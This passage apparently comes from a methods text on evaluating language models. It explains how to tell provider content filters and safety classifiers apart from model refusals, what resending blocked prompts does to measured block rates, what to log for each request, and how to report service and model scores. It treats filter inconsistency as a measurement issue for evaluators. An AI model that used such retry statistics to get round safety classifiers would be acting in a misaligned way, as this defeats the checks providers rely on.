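The rule makes sense if the filter sometimes misses a forbidden passage but rarely blocks a harmless one. A block is then strong evidence that the prompt contains something forbidden, while a pass may only mean that the filter missed it. If a forbidden prompt gets through one time in six, as in the two passes and ten blocks above, relying on a single pass would mislead the evaluator about such a prompt one time in six, and relying on three passes in a row would do so only one time in 216.

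That calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, which they may not have been. If those twelve attempts were the only ones, both passes came before all the blocks. Chance would produce this order once in 66 cases, so the filter may have changed between the passes and the blocks, or the requests may have gone to different servers. Three passes within a minute could then all come from one period when requests were less likely to be blocked. Spreading the attempts over several hours would make the rule more reliable.

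Resending a rejected prompt makes sense when a filter sometimes blocks prompts it would otherwise accept. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected four requests to GPT-6 Luna with an HTTP 400 and the code `invalid_prompt`, which indicates a possible violation of its usage policy. The researchers resent each request once, and all four returned valid answers, so a single rejection was weak evidence of how the service would treat the same prompt next time. Under rules fixed in advance, the researchers did not count the four rejections as attempts. From 29 October 2026, they changed the rule for later cases to count a rejection as a refusal without resending the prompt.

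Either rule is defensible if the evaluator applies it to every model, but results after resending understate how often a filter blocks requests. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of all requests at random. If the evaluator resends each blocked request once, 4% remain blocked, and after a second resend, 0.8%. Customers who don't resend would still lose 20% of their requests. The evaluator should therefore publish the block rate for first attempts and report results after resending separately.

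When the filter checks answers, its decision can change simply because the model writes something different. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds (programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools) on a benchmark of general research questions. The error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" appeared in 28 records from Claude models. Because Starace's software repeated failed runs, these records came from only 21 attempts. Fifteen of the attempts stayed blocked, four succeeded on a later run, and two ended in a different error.

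All 28 records came from two harmless questions. One asked for a word from a Michael Jackson song, and the other for a word that an amendment had deleted from a US court rule. With the simplest scaffold, the filter stopped one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's three attempts at the song question. With another scaffold, it stopped all three of Claude Haiku 4.5's attempts. A filter for copyrighted lyrics would explain the blocks on the song question, but not obviously those on the court rule question. Starace couldn't check this because the logs didn't include the text the model was writing when the filter blocked it.

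In seven of the records, the model hadn't completed a single message. It had probably begun to write, since the error refers to output, but an evaluator might mistake these cases for requests blocked before they reached the model. The 15 attempts that stayed blocked are 0.24% of the 6,255 that Starace planned, too few to affect the comparison much. If many more attempts were blocked this way, the filter would account for part of the difference between scaffolds.

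### Blocks, empty accounts and software faults

Starace's logs contained far more requests that failed for reasons unrelated to content. The Anthropic account ran out of credit twice, and the service rejected 1,446 requests, equal to 39% of the attempts planned for Claude models. The logs showed zero tokens and zero working time for these requests. They were upstream blocks, and a program that identified content blocks by their zero token counts would have miscounted these rejections as content blocks. Starace removed them and reran the attempts after paying.

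Another 314 records failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. Many of these failures ended in an HTTP 400, the same status that Z.ai and Moonshot used for forbidden content. Not all of them were rerun, and the way Starace scored them changed the main result. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 percentage points with these records counted as wrong and 28 with them left out.

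*Code as a Weapon* (2026) used a harmless control request to rule out an outage or a limit on the access key. The researchers had several models sort a collection of prompts, and requests to one of them, gpt-oss-120b, returned an HTTP 403 for 123 prompts. They sent "Say OK" to the same model with the same key during the same period and got an answer in under a second. They concluded that a provider behind the OpenRouter gateway was filtering content before it reached the model.

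Blocks can also affect a benchmark when the blocked model is the judge, as it was here. Of the 123 missing verdicts, 115 concerned one collection of 520 harmful prompts. If the evaluator averages only the remaining verdicts, the result leaves out 22% of that collection, and those prompts are probably among its clearest cases.

Evaluators can also look for the wording or field that each provider uses to signal a block. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) searches the complete log of each run for a set phrase from OpenAI, another from xAI, and the stop reason "refusal" from Anthropic. It calls these matches API refusals and separates them from refusals that the model writes. It lists no such sign for Google, the fourth provider in the study, so blocked Google requests could go unrecognised.

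### Exact matching when the evaluator runs the guardrail

An evaluator who runs the guardrail can count exact copies of its block message, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their main measure is the guardrail's share of all refusals:

share = guardrail blocks ÷ (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The guardrail, the models and the underlying requests stayed the same, and only the text that the guardrail received changed.

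| Text given to the guardrail | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder without the request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The prompt as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| A plain version of the request | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed guardrail would never receive the plain version of a request that the sender worded differently. But an evaluator can accidentally give the guardrail the plain version if the test software stores only one version of each prompt. The 99% figure then reflects the test software more than the guardrail.

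None of this would have been visible in the total number of refusals. In another comparison, a system with one guardrail refused all 100 prompts, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. A system with a different guardrail refused 91 prompts, none of them because of the guardrail.

Zhang and colleagues warn against counting messages as blocks when they only resemble the block message, since a model's own refusal may resemble it too. They ran the models for this comparison on their own hardware, where no provider's filter could add blocks. For hosted models, they score an empty reply as a refusal, which would mix the provider's blocks with the model's refusals.

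A filter that matches typical refusal phrases can find refusals quite well, but it doesn't show whether a model or a guardrail wrote them. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), such a filter flagged 67 replies as refusals, and a check by hand confirmed 63. The other four were long answers that contained one of the phrases in the middle. An evaluator who doesn't know the block message has to infer the source of a refusal from a statistical comparison with harmless prompts.

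### Anthropic's stop reason, and answers from another model

An evaluator can mistake the stop reason "refusal" for the model's own decision when it comes from a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several Claude models have such classifiers, which can decline a request. The reply is then an HTTP 200 with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

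A classifier can act before any output or partway through an answer. If it acts before any output, the text is empty and the output count is zero, but the reply still reports input tokens (412 in Anthropic's example). That count shows that the service measured the prompt but doesn't prove that the model processed it. Billing doesn't settle this either, because Anthropic charges for early blocks in three categories, including "bio", to discourage attempts to get around its safeguards, and doesn't charge for those in the "cyber" category.

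One of the charged categories covers prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, for example in a separate "reasoning" field. An evaluator who adds such a field to an ordinary benchmark to make answers easier to grade may trigger blocks on harmless questions.

Developers can also have Anthropic automatically send a declined request to another Claude model. The evaluator then receives a normal answer, but a benchmark that records only the requested model would credit Claude Fable 5 with an answer by Claude Opus 4.8. The `model` field names the model that answered. The time to first token includes the declined attempt, so the substitute also looks slower than it is. In a long conversation, the service may send later turns straight to the substitute for about an hour. Leaving this option off is simplest when testing one model.

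### What to record for each request

Zhu and colleagues keep the prompt's identifier, the system tested, the response status, a separate mark for provider blocks, any text returned and the disclosure level. The problems in the other studies suggest a somewhat longer record:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Prompt identifier, attempt number and time | Whether the filter is consistent, and how much resending changed |
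| Provider, region and gateway | Which filters the request could have met |
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether a substitute wrote the answer |
| Status code, error code and full message | Whether content, credit or a fault stopped the request |
| Stop reason, exactly as returned | Whether the answer ended normally |
| All text returned, including partial answers | Whether it matches a known block message |
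| Token counts, time to first token and total time | Whether a model is likely to have run |
| Text given to any guardrail the evaluator runs | Whether the guardrail saw what a sender would send |

The evaluator should keep the stop reason in its original form because services spell it differently. Potash's program checked for "max_tokens" to discard answers that had reached the length limit, but Gemini returned "MAX_TOKENS", so the program accepted its truncated answers as moves. This spoiled 33 of Gemini's 68 games, including all eight with 1,024 paragraphs. Gemini lost those eight, but won six of them when Potash reran them with less reasoning. The corrected program gives a warning for any unrecognized stop reason.

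With this record, the evaluator can label each request as an answer, a model refusal, a content block or a technical failure, and keep a fifth label for unclear cases. Technical failures should be run again under the same conditions for every model, and any that remain should be left out and reported. The evaluator can then publish two scores:

service score = successes ÷ (all remaining requests)

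model score = successes ÷ (all remaining requests − content blocks)

"Successes" here are whatever outcomes the benchmark counts, which in BioDisclose are harmful disclosures. Both denominators include model refusals, because the model produced them. The second denominator excludes output blocks, because the evaluator never sees the finished answer.

The service score suits customers who will use the model with its filters in place. The model score is more useful to researchers studying the model itself, but it covers only the prompts that reached the model. An evaluator should report both scores and the number of blocked prompts. For Claude Opus 5.5 on GlobeBench, these would be 26.35% for the service, 44.9% for the model and 675 blocks among 1,632 prompts. To rank models by model score, the evaluator should recalculate it using only the prompts that no provider blocked for any of the models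 compared.
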